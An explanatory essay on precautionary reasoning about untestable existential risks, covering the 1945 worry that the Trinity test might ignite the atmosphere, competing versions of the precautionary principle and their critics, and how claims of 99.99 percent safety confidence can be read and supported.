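# Precautionary reasoning about existential risks when the worst outcome cannot be tested

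## Experiments whose worst outcome cannot be tested in advance

Precautionary reasoning about existential risks deals with activities that carry a small, uncertain chance of a disaster from which humanity could not recover. For some of these activities, the only complete test is to carry them out, so anyone who wants to judge the danger beforehand must rely on theory, calculation and indirect evidence. Physicists first faced this problem in earnest during the Second World War, when the United States was building the atomic bomb. Before they exploded the first one, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, several of them had asked whether the explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere, a question they could answer only by calculation.

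### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere, according to Physics Today. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and heats whatever surrounds it. At sufficiently high temperatures, light nuclei can fuse, which also releases energy. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, might fuse near the bomb and heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. The theorists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

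J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the matter seriously enough to bring it to his superior, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Nautilus, Compton drove him to a lake to talk in secret. Hans Bethe, later the head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

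Nitrogen fusion can spread through the air only if it supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly apart at high speed, collide with other nuclei and heat them. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is very transparent to this radiation, so the energy leaves the burning region. If *G* is the energy that fusion supplies each second at a given temperature, and *L* is the energy that radiation carries away each second, then the ratio *L*/*G* is a safety factor. As long as it stays above one, the burning dies out.

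In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) explained why the sun can keep burning when air and water cannot. Radiation takes a very long time to escape the sun, so the interior stays hot, whereas a small hot region in air or water loses its heat almost at once. He added that a bomb contains many times more inert than active material, which keeps the surrounding air down to about 1 million degrees, compared with some 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at the star's temperature, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon, one of the most important in stars, takes several million years to use up the carbon. Bethe estimated that this is at least 10<sup>14</sup> times too slow for an explosion.

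Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller analysis in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Bethe remembered that Konopinski had worked on the problem at Los Alamos and that the answer was clear before the test. The report therefore probably preserves the wartime reasoning, but it is not a record of the analysis anyone had in July 1945.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that any two nitrogen nuclei that came close enough to touch would react. Radiation losses still exceeded the gains from fusion at every temperature they examined. Their one concern was that the margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of less than three at around a hundred billion degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a large volume of air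 to that temperature, and no bomb then under consideration came close. In a heated region of the necessary size, the electrons would also lose more energy by colliding with the outgoing radiation, an effect Compton had discovered two decades earlier.

The abstract of "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends by calling a chain reaction in air impossible, but the last page says only that it would be unreasonable to expect one. The paper allows a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than the one it analyses. It also notes that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could cause shock and radioactive contamination "catastrophic on a world-wide scale". It calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

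That last admission matches a recollection by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Los Alamos. A colleague there asked him to check a calculation of the chance that the test bomb would ignite the atmosphere (Hamming, 1998). Hamming found the arithmetic correct, but he could not vouch for the formulas for the likelihood of reactions in oxygen and nitrogen, since "there could be no experiments at the needed energy levels". The colleague replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics.

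Bethe was less worried about the same gap. He argued that the particles around a real bomb move at energies below those that laboratories normally used, and that theory had proved reliable whenever physicists extended it to lower energies. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bethe was writing about air at a million degrees, and the report's narrowest margin lies at a temperature roughly a hundred thousand times higher. Bethe's calculation is more relevant to the bomb that the physicists actually exploded. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also judged that the report had refuted the possibility fairly definitively, on well-established physical principles.

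### Three in a million, or impossible

The three-in-a-million figure that people now attach to the episode appears in neither the report nor Bethe's article. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *American Weekly*. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reproduces the passage. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would vaporise the Earth, but that the figure came out slightly lower and the work went on. H. C. Dudley repeated the number in the *Bulletin* in 1975. Bethe replied the next year, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

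(Retelling has not been kind to the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than what Buck printed.)

Buck's article is fair evidence that Compton spoke of a limit. Kent reasons that Compton could easily have said so if she had misunderstood him, and that he had every motive to, since a national magazine had described him as gambling with the future of humanity. Compton lived until 1962 and, as AI Impacts notes, was still lecturing in the month before he died. His silence is still weak evidence. Bethe maintained that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but he was better placed to judge the physics than to know what Compton had told her.

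The article is poor evidence that anyone *calculated* a chance of three in a million. Kent found nothing in the Konopinski report from which to derive that number, or any probability at all. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if an honest calculation had produced a figure just under the limit that the man in charge had chosen.

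Two recollections from decades later hint that people at Los Alamos discussed probabilities. Hamming remembered his visitor describing the result of the calculation as a probability. In a recorded reminiscence published by Web of Stories, Teller spoke of a wartime assurance of "one in a million", which later measurements and calculations improved to "none at all, call it one in many trillions". He gave no derivation for either number, and they read most naturally as ways of saying "very sure" and "even more sure".

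Bethe's statement is better supported. He had done the first calculation himself, he could explain every step, and by his own account he watched the test without thinking about the atmosphere. His wording became firmer over time. He told a Senate committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and his 1946 article asked for a new and detailed examination before any test of an improved bomb. By 1976 he was calling ignition impossible. But in one respect he was right from the start to resist talk of odds. If nuclear physics is as physicists believe it to be, the air around a fission bomb cannot sustain a fusion reaction, so no fraction of explosions, such as one in 300,000, would ignite it.

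In 1945, Compton had to decide how far to trust the theory and the people who had applied it, and doubt about either comes in degrees. Bethe partly conceded this in 1946, when he allowed that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong somewhere that mattered. Calling the catastrophe "impossible" does not quantify that chance. The safe outcome of the test doesn't either, because the world was almost as likely to survive a risk of three in a million as a risk of zero.

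### What sets such cases apart

On the morning of the test, Bethe had a more ordinary worry. He had helped design the initiator, which starts the chain reaction in the bomb, and he feared that it would fail and the bomb would fizzle. This section is about worries like Teller's, where the worst outcome cannot be tested in advance, rather than worries like Bethe's.

If the bomb had fizzled, the physicists would have found the fault, rebuilt the initiator and tried again. Engineers learn about bridges and aircraft the same way, sometimes after fatal failures. Igniting the atmosphere would have allowed *no recovery*, because nobody would have been left to correct the mistake. There was also *no precedent* from which to estimate how often such explosions go wrong, because no one had ever exploded an atomic bomb. Bethe could point to the stars, where the elements of air and water exist at high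 temperatures without exploding, but he treated this as supplementary evidence because astronomers' knowledge of the temperatures inside stars was itself theoretical.

Finally, *no full test* was possible short of the act itself, though physicists could test parts of the argument. According to a history from Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the far hotter hydrogen bomb had revived the question of ignition, so a researcher there built a source of fast nitrogen ions in 1950 and prepared it for a cyclotron experiment the following spring. Such an experiment can safely show how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but not whether a fire, once lit, would spread through the open air. That depends on the whole system, and a small hot region loses heat in ways that a large one might not.

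These three features come in degrees. The hard cases have all three, but a case may have one without the others. A new vaccine, for example, has no precedent, yet its makers can try it on a few volunteers.

### Terms, and the question

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Igniting the atmosphere would have been an existential catastrophe, unlike losing the bomb, the test site and everyone on it.

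A *safety argument* is the whole chain of theory, modelling, calculation and evidence that someone offers to show that an activity will not cause a catastrophe. The one for Trinity included the quantum theory of nuclear collisions, a model of energy gained and lost, and the calculations that Hamming checked.

Kent insists on distinguishing a *risk estimate* from a *risk bound*. An estimate is a figure for how probable a catastrophe is, as Compton's three in a million purports to be. A bound is a figure that the probability does not exceed, so the probability could still be zero. In one of Kent's examples, physicists inferred from the observed rate of supernovae that a new particle collider had less than two chances in 100 million of destroying the Earth during its ten-year run. This was a bound, so it was consistent with no danger at all.

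*Expected deaths* are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. AI Impacts applies this to Compton's limit, multiplying three in a million by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion to get roughly 7,000. The actual toll would have been either everyone or no one, but we can use the product to compare such a gamble with more familiar harms.

How improbable must a catastrophe be before anyone may risk it, and how could they know that it is that improbable? Kent observed in 2003 that no one seemed to have seriously examined even the first question.

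The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established that harm. On this view, people who want to run an experiment must first make an exceptionally strong case that it is safe. Even 99.99 percent confidence may be too little, because it leaves a one in ten thousand chance of losing everything. Opponents argue that nobody can meet this standard for anything truly new, because someone can always imagine a way it could lead to disaster. A society that waited until it had ruled out every such possibility, they say, would give up valuable research, including some that would have protected it from other dangers.

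## What the precautionary principle says

People have worded the precautionary principle in many ways, and whether it would stop an experiment depends on the wording. In the 1970s, West German lawmakers banned certain substances that they suspected of damaging forests, although the evidence was inconclusive. The German name for the idea, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, became "precautionary principle" in English. According to Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), it first had a major place in an international treaty in 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to protect their fisheries from pollution. Supporters could point to asbestos, because by the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

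These rules were written with fish, forests and chemicals in mind, so it takes some care to work out what they require of an experiment that might end the world.

### Rio and Wingspread

The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that states should apply the precautionary approach widely, according to their capabilities. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

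In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a foundation's headquarters in Racine, Wisconsin, to define the principle. Their statement, reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The decision process must be open, informed and democratic, include the people who may be affected, and examine all alternatives, including doing nothing.

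Principle 15 rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. A government that declines to act because a measure is too expensive, or because voters dislike it, does not violate the principle. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone could take no precautions and still comply, so long as they never cited scientific uncertainty as their reason. The Wingspread statement requires action and sets no limit on cost. It also applies to any harm, whereas Principle 15 covers only serious or irreversible damage.

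The first sentence of the Wingspread statement uses the passive voice, so it does not specify who must take precautionary measures or who must pay for them. As Turner and Hartzell note, it also does not put the burden of proof on the proponent; the statement adds that requirement separately.

The two texts would have applied differently to the Trinity test. Principle 15 would have stopped Oppenheimer from using the lack of proof that the air could burn as a reason to skip the calculation. He never made that argument, and the calculation required few resources. The Wingspread statement would have required the physicists to present their case openly to everyone the explosion might affect, which means everyone on Earth, and a secret wartime project could not have done that.

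### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An activity can go ahead on such evidence if it counts as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, but not if its proponent must first show that it is safe.

A rule that puts the burden of proof on proponents requires them to meet some threshold of proof, just as the opposite rule requires opponents to meet one. The objection that such a rule would stop all progress assumes that proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misconception. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to specify what proponents must show, with what kind of evidence and to what standard.

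When nobody can test whether the disaster would happen, both critics and proponents have only theory and indirect evidence, so whichever side has to meet a very high standard of proof will probably fail. The main question is then how high that standard should be.

The burden of proof also affects how much people find out about an activity's risks. Arcuri (2007), as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that proponents who must demonstrate safety have a reason to investigate it, but may prefer not to look if their activity counts as safe by default. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. Opponents would offer some evidence that serious or irreversible harm might follow, and proponents would then have to supply information about the activity to get it approved.

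This arrangement suits untestable disasters better than either extreme, because opponents couldn't halt an experiment just by imagining that it might go wrong, but they also wouldn't have to prove a danger that only the disaster could prove. When Teller raised his question in 1942, he would have met the opponents' share of the burden of proof, since he named the fuel, the reaction and the way it might spread.

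### Manson's three slots

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle has the same three parts, which Turner and Hartzell summarise. The *damage condition* specifies the harmful effect that an activity might have. The *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the effect. The *remedy* is what decision makers should do if the activity meets both conditions, which may be anything from funding research on alternatives to stopping the activity.

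In an imaginary case, physicists plan to use a particle collider to smash heavy nuclei together at an energy that no machine has reached. A theorist points out that, on one speculative hypothesis, the collisions could create a particle that turns all the matter it touches into more of itself, until it has consumed the Earth. Nobody has observed such a particle or proved that it cannot exist.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
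|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | Destruction of the Earth | Destruction of the Earth |
| Knowledge condition | Scientists can describe a credible mechanism but have not established that it would operate | Nobody has shown that the disaster is impossible |
| Remedy | Take cost-effective precautions without waiting for certainty | Do not run the experiment |
| Verdict | Review the danger first, then run the collider unless the review finds a serious problem | Do not run the collider |

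The damage condition is the same in both columns, so the different verdicts come entirely from the other two slots. Those slots can vary independently. For example, a rule that required a short review whenever anyone could imagine a catastrophe would have the weakest possible knowledge condition, but few people would object to it.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) quotes a version from Daniel Steel that lies somewhere between the columns. Under this version, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe. Whether the principle applies to the collider then depends on what counts as plausible. The philosopher David Resnik, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, separates plausibility from probability. A hypothesis can be plausible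 because, for example, it is coherent or resembles something already known, even if we think it almost impossible that the threat will materialise. The theorist's particle might be plausible by that standard.

Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of remedy. People can abstain from the activity, make the harm less likely, reduce the damage while the activity continues, or repair the damage afterwards. If the harm is the end of the world, the damage can't be reduced and nobody would be left to repair it, so only the first two remedies remain. This helps explain why debates about untestable disasters so quickly become debates about bans.

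The knowledge condition is harder to set than the remedy. If it requires a lot of evidence, the principle will not apply to the poorly understood threats people wanted it for, but if it requires very little, the principle is open to the objection that it forbids everything.

### Whether the strong version forbids every option

The version that Manson called the *catastrophe principle* combines a catastrophic damage condition with the weakest possible knowledge condition, so it calls for a remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible for all anyone knows. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. A familiar reply to Pascal is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. The mere possibility of punishment therefore counts against belief as well as for it.

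The catastrophe principle has the same difficulty with the collider, because it forbids the physicists both to run the experiment and to cancel it. If they cancel it, they may miss a discovery that humanity would one day need to survive, or they may take jobs designing weapons and start a fatal war. These outcomes are far-fetched, but nobody can show that they are impossible.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized the objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He took the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Since regulation always carries some possible risk too, the principle rules out both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein's *Precautions & nature* concludes that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all". He thinks it appears to give guidance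 only because people concentrate on some risks and ignore others. He does not object to weak versions such as Principle 15.

Sunstein's objection succeeds against any version of the principle that responds to the mere possibility of harm, but its opponents reply that hardly anyone defends such a version. According to Randall (2011), whose reply appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein tacitly assumes that every risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. But most formulations mention serious harm, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal.

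This defence is only partial. The Wingspread statement covers threats of harm without requiring the harm to be serious, so Sunstein was criticising a real version of the principle. Restricting the principle to catastrophes would not answer the objection either, because Manson's version already has that restriction. To answer it, a defender has to make the knowledge condition stricter.

Rupert Read, a philosopher who defends the principle, asks people to consider precaution "in the round". He argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that a person who never leaves the house for fear of traffic is not being cautious, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. He concedes that weighing the dangers brings back some calculation, but he thinks most decisions depend on judgement that no calculation can replace. He also argues that all inquiry has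 to take some things for granted, so precaution does not require taking mad threats seriously.

That deals with the physicists who start a war, but it is less helpful with the theorist's particle, because people disagree about whether the particle is a mad threat or a merely speculative one. The risks in the traffic example are also easier to compare, because there are statistics on road accidents and lack of exercise but none on runaway particles or missed discoveries.

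### Whether the principle is incoherent

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems to show that no version of the principle can satisfy certain requirements of rational choice when a decision may have fatal results. His argument does not require exact probabilities, which decision makers often lack. Instead, they rank outcomes from best to worst and compare likelihoods in words such as "extremely likely" and "not very likely". A cut-off separates the fatal outcomes from the rest.

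Peterson's first theorem uses a simple version of the principle, under which a decision-maker should prefer the act less likely to have a fatal outcome, and rank two acts equally if they are equally likely to have one. He combines this with a condition called *covariance*, under which an act is better, other things being equal, if its bad outcomes are less likely.

Suppose the physicists can run the collider in two ways, with the same chance of destroying the Earth but different chances of making a discovery. The simple principle requires them to rank the two plans equally, but Covariance requires them to prefer the plan more likely to produce the discovery, so they cannot satisfy both. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) showed that these two conditions are enough for a contradiction, without the other assumptions of the original proof.

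A defender can easily avoid the problem by dropping the rule about equal ranking. Safety would then come first, and other benefits would break ties. Stewart acknowledges that a precautionary reasoner may want to do this.

The second theorem is harder to escape, because its version of the principle contains no such rule. Boyer-Kassem sets out its four premises:

- *Precaution.* If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
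- *Archimedes.* If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better ordinary outcome, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome will make up for it precisely.
- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, do not prefer the other.
- *Total order.* Any two acts can be compared. If someone prefers A to B, they do not also prefer B to A. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

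The argument depends most on the Archimedean premise. Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble devised by Steel that gives a player an equal chance of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 or losing 10. If ten percentage points of probability move from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5, the gamble becomes worse. If ten points also move from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5, the gamble is as good as before, with an average result of zero. The Archimedean premise holds that a compensating change of this kind always exists, even when the worst outcome is fatal.

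The collider shows why this conflicts with precaution. Suppose that the physicists could run it more gently, which would make both a discovery and a disaster less likely. By the Archimedean premise, there is some reduction in the risk of disaster that would leave them indifferent between the two plans. But if that reduction is large enough to count under the precaution premise, they must prefer the gentler plan. They cannot both prefer it and be indifferent. (The formal proof is more complicated, but this is the conflict behind it.)

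Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its premises. People generally adopt the precautionary principle because they believe some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh. The Archimedean premise assumes the opposite, that one can always trade a little fatal risk for ordinary gains. Someone who never accepted that premise does not contradict themselves by adopting the principle.

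He also objects that the precaution premise counts only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a repair team must fix a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, for illustration, that plan Y kills the team in one scenario with a probability of 10 percent, while plan X kills it in any of six other scenarios, each with a probability of about 4 percent. The precaution premise favors plan X because 4 percent is less than 10 percent, even though plan X's total risk of about 24 percent is more than twice plan Y's. This matters for existential risks because an experiment may have several ways to cause disaster, and a sensible rule would add up their probabilities.

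His remaining objection is that Peterson assumes a known list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. Nobody foresaw, for example, that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. Peterson replied that likelihoods only need to be rankable in principle, perhaps once more information is available. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) conceded the point about likelihoods, but not about values. Peterson in turn admitted that the intuition behind his Archimedean premise was "at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, not that precaution is incoherent.

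He doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to outcomes with no common measure of value, but Stewart did. Stewart's versions allow for likelihoods that nobody can compare, do not require a complete ranking of options, and use a much weaker Archimedean condition. So defenders cannot escape the theorem just by pointing out that values are hard to compare. Stewart also doubts that the principle has any interesting use until someone has specified some of the outcomes, at least roughly. That seems right for experiments like the collider, where people become alarmed when someone describes a particular way the world might end.

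Defenders can still consistently reject even the weaker trade-off, but they must then give up any benefit, however large, for any reduction in catastrophic risk that is big enough to count. Whether the principle is tolerable then depends on the words "negligibly unlikely" in the precaution premise. A regulator assessing a pesticide that might cause a few deaths can choose a low probability and ignore any risk below it. But people disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is negligible, and the principle does not settle the disagreement.

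Peterson thought that precaution could guide what decision makers believe, even if it could not tell them how to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a preference for false alarms over missed dangers. For example, a regulator would rather believe that a safe substance is harmful than that a harmful one is safe. Critics worry that people who always give more weight to bad news will end up with a distorted picture of the world. A decision maker with this preference would at least treat ambiguous evidence about an untestable experiment as a reason for further checks.

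### Steel's repair

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) tried to keep the principle as a guide to action while avoiding paralysis. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his account, Steel starts from a general requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Making this a usable rule requires specifying a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution, which are essentially Manson's three slots.

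Steel then requires the three to be in proportion, which he defines by two tests. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle may not recommend both for and against the same precaution. *Efficiency* means that people should choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. To find a suitable version, people decide what level of safety they want and then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent results.

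Someone applying the principle to the collider would first require only a bare possibility of disaster. The principle would then recommend cancelling the experiment but also recommend against cancelling it, since that too might conceivably lead to disaster, so this version fails the consistency test. The next step would be to require a scientifically plausible mechanism. If the theorist's particle meets that standard and the stories about lost discoveries do not, the principle recommends a precaution against the particle and does not recommend against that precaution. The efficiency test then favours a review over a permanent ban, provided the review achieves the chosen level of safety.

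So Steel answers Manson and Sunstein when one of the two catastrophes is merely invented. He also argues from history that regulators need such a principle because they have repeatedly acted too late on real threats. He attributes this partly to the people who profit from a hazard in the short term, who tend to have more influence than those it may harm later. When Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that many had involved no regulation at all, and that most of the others had been mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence about environmental regulation but weaker evidence about existential risks, because people could recover from every case in the record. Such cases also do not show what would be lost by banning a whole field of research.

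Steel's account has more trouble when acting and not acting could each plausibly lead to catastrophe. For example, a system that deflects asteroids might one day stop a large one from wiping out humanity, but somebody could also use it to push a harmless asteroid *towards* Earth. Scientists can describe a mechanism for either disaster, so a version of the principle that requires only a plausible mechanism recommends against both building the system and not building it.

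One could make the knowledge condition strict enough that only one danger met it, for example by requiring an estimate based on past frequencies. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth, but nobody has a record from which to estimate how often people would misuse such a system. The principle would then recommend building the system. It would be consistent, but only because it ignored the less understood danger, which might also be the more probable one. That seems to violate Steel's own starting point, that uncertainty must not excuse inaction.

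In some cases, a third option avoids the dilemma. Governments could build telescopes to look for dangerous asteroids and build a deflection system only if they found one, provided they would still have time. But when catastrophe is plausible under every available option, governments cannot choose among them by consistency alone. Someone has to judge which catastrophe is more probable, and the people who rely on that judgement need to know how confident they can be in it.

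## What 99.99 percent confidence means and how it could be earned

Suppose the physicists who want to run the collider announce that they are 99.99 percent confident it is safe. Of two listeners who agree about the physics, one may be reassured and the other horrified, because the announcement has at least two possible meanings. The danger under one meaning can easily be a thousand times the danger under the other.

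### Two readings of one figure

On the *risk reading*, the physicists mean that the experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 820,000.

On the *argument reading*, the physicists think their safety argument has a 99.99 percent chance of being sound, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error in its theory, model or calculation that undermines it. If the argument is unsound, they have no good reason to call the experiment safe, but it may well be safe anyway. For instance, if Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made a mistake about radiation losses, the air would probably still not have burned.

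To turn the argument reading into a risk, we need another number: the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. Suppose that this is 1 in 1,000, and that a sound argument rules out disaster altogether. The risk is then 1 in 10 million, and the expected deaths come to 820. The same 99.99 percent gives very different results as this other number changes:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Risk of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
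|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

The two readings agree only in the top row, where disaster is certain unless the argument holds. Choosing a row is difficult because, if the physicists' theory is wrong, it can't be used to work out what would happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suppose for an example that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, but they warn that this chance is generally even harder to evaluate than the chance of a flaw.

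Much of the dispute about whether 99.99 percent confidence is enough arises because people interpret the figure differently. A critic who calls it reckless is multiplying 1 in 10,000 by the population of the world. A physicist who calls it an extraordinarily high standard may mean that colleagues have checked the argument about as thoroughly as people ever check anything. Both could be right. Even if they agree on an interpretation, they may still disagree about whether the research justifies 820 expected deaths, or 820,000.

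### How small risks add up

Read as a statement of risk, 99.99 percent confidence allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, which also looks worse as a policy for many ventures than as a single decision. If *p* is the chance that one venture ends in catastrophe, the chance that at least one of *n* independent ventures does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 1 percent for a hundred ventures and about 9.5 percent for a thousand. After roughly 6,900, catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk from a hundred ventures below 1 in 10,000, a society would have to hold the risk of each to about one in a million.

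This calculation assumes that the ventures are independent, which is reasonable for a hundred different experiments in different fields but not for a hundred runs of one collider that all rely on the same safety argument. If that argument is sound, every run is safe, so on the argument reading the total risk from all the runs cannot exceed 1 in 10,000, however many there are. If a hundred experiments rely on a hundred separate arguments, however, the chance that at least one of the arguments is unsound is close to 1 percent.

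### What testing can show

Engineers usually support a claim of high reliability with tests. If a device fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For large *n*, this chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if engineers run *n* trials and see no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

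To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, engineers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. For 99.99 percent confidence, they need about 92,000. Someone who starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely needs fewer. On that assumption, the chance that the next trial fails after *n* straight successes is 1/(*n* + 2), which reaches 1 in 10,000 after about 10,000 successes. That is still a lot of trials, and the lower figure depends on a starting assumption that the tests don't justify.

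The trials must also be *representative*, meaning that they resemble the use people care about. Thousands of low-energy collisions provide little evidence about a danger that, according to the theorist who proposed it, appears only at an energy no machine has reached.

Software engineers had run into these limits by the early 1990s, when computers were already controlling some airliners. The usual target was at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) found that if engineers begin with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watch it run for some period without failing, they can give it only an even chance of running for the same period again. To be even that confident of a billion hours without failure, they would have to watch it run without failing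 for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered other sources of confidence, such as good engineering practice, the record of similar products and mathematical models of the system's structure. Combining these with tests let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not nearly high enough. They concluded that no method at the time could show that complex software was that reliable.

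Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected test time of more than a million years on one computer, or over a century with 10,000 copies running at once. They also examined writing several versions of a program separately and using the majority output, so that each version would need only modest reliability. This works if the versions fail independently, but proving independence to the required standard would take just as much testing.

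(Neither paper shows that the software was dangerous. A program may fail less than once in a billion hours without anybody being able to demonstrate it.)

Physicists cannot justify 99.99 percent confidence that a collider is safe by running it and counting failures. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, 30,000 test runs would have a 95 percent chance of destroying it. Physicists therefore have to rely on their confidence in the argument that the collider is safe.

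### How often near-certainty has been wrong

NASA once gave an official reliability figure above 99.99 percent for the space shuttle. According to Perlmutter (2024), the investigation of the 1986 *Challenger* accident found that the agency had predicted one failure in 100,000 launches, despite having strong evidence against this. *Challenger* broke up on the shuttle's 25th mission. By the rule of three, the 24 earlier successes could rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent. The programme lost two crews in its 135 flights.

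One agency's mistake proves little about experts in general, especially when the agency had a launch schedule to defend. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied more systematically how often people are right when they feel sure. In one experiment, they gave people more than a hundred pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. The participants also stated the odds that each answer was right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time. Odds of 10,000 to 1 are equivalent to 99.99 percent confidence, but when participants gave odds between that and a million to 1, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time.

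The researchers suspected that people might not understand odds, so they repeated the experiment after a twenty-minute lecture on them. The participants were still overconfident. The researchers then asked other participants to bet money on the answers they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, and most agreed, on terms that would have lost them money.

This is good evidence that ordinary people misuse extreme odds, but it may exaggerate how badly calibrated they are in general. In experiments by Gigerenzer and his co-authors, overconfidence largely disappeared when the questions were a random sample from a familiar subject, such as the sizes of German cities, rather than a set that someone had picked. People who pick questions tend to choose cases in which the usual clues mislead. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* also reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge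 players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, all of whom get regular feedback on their judgements.

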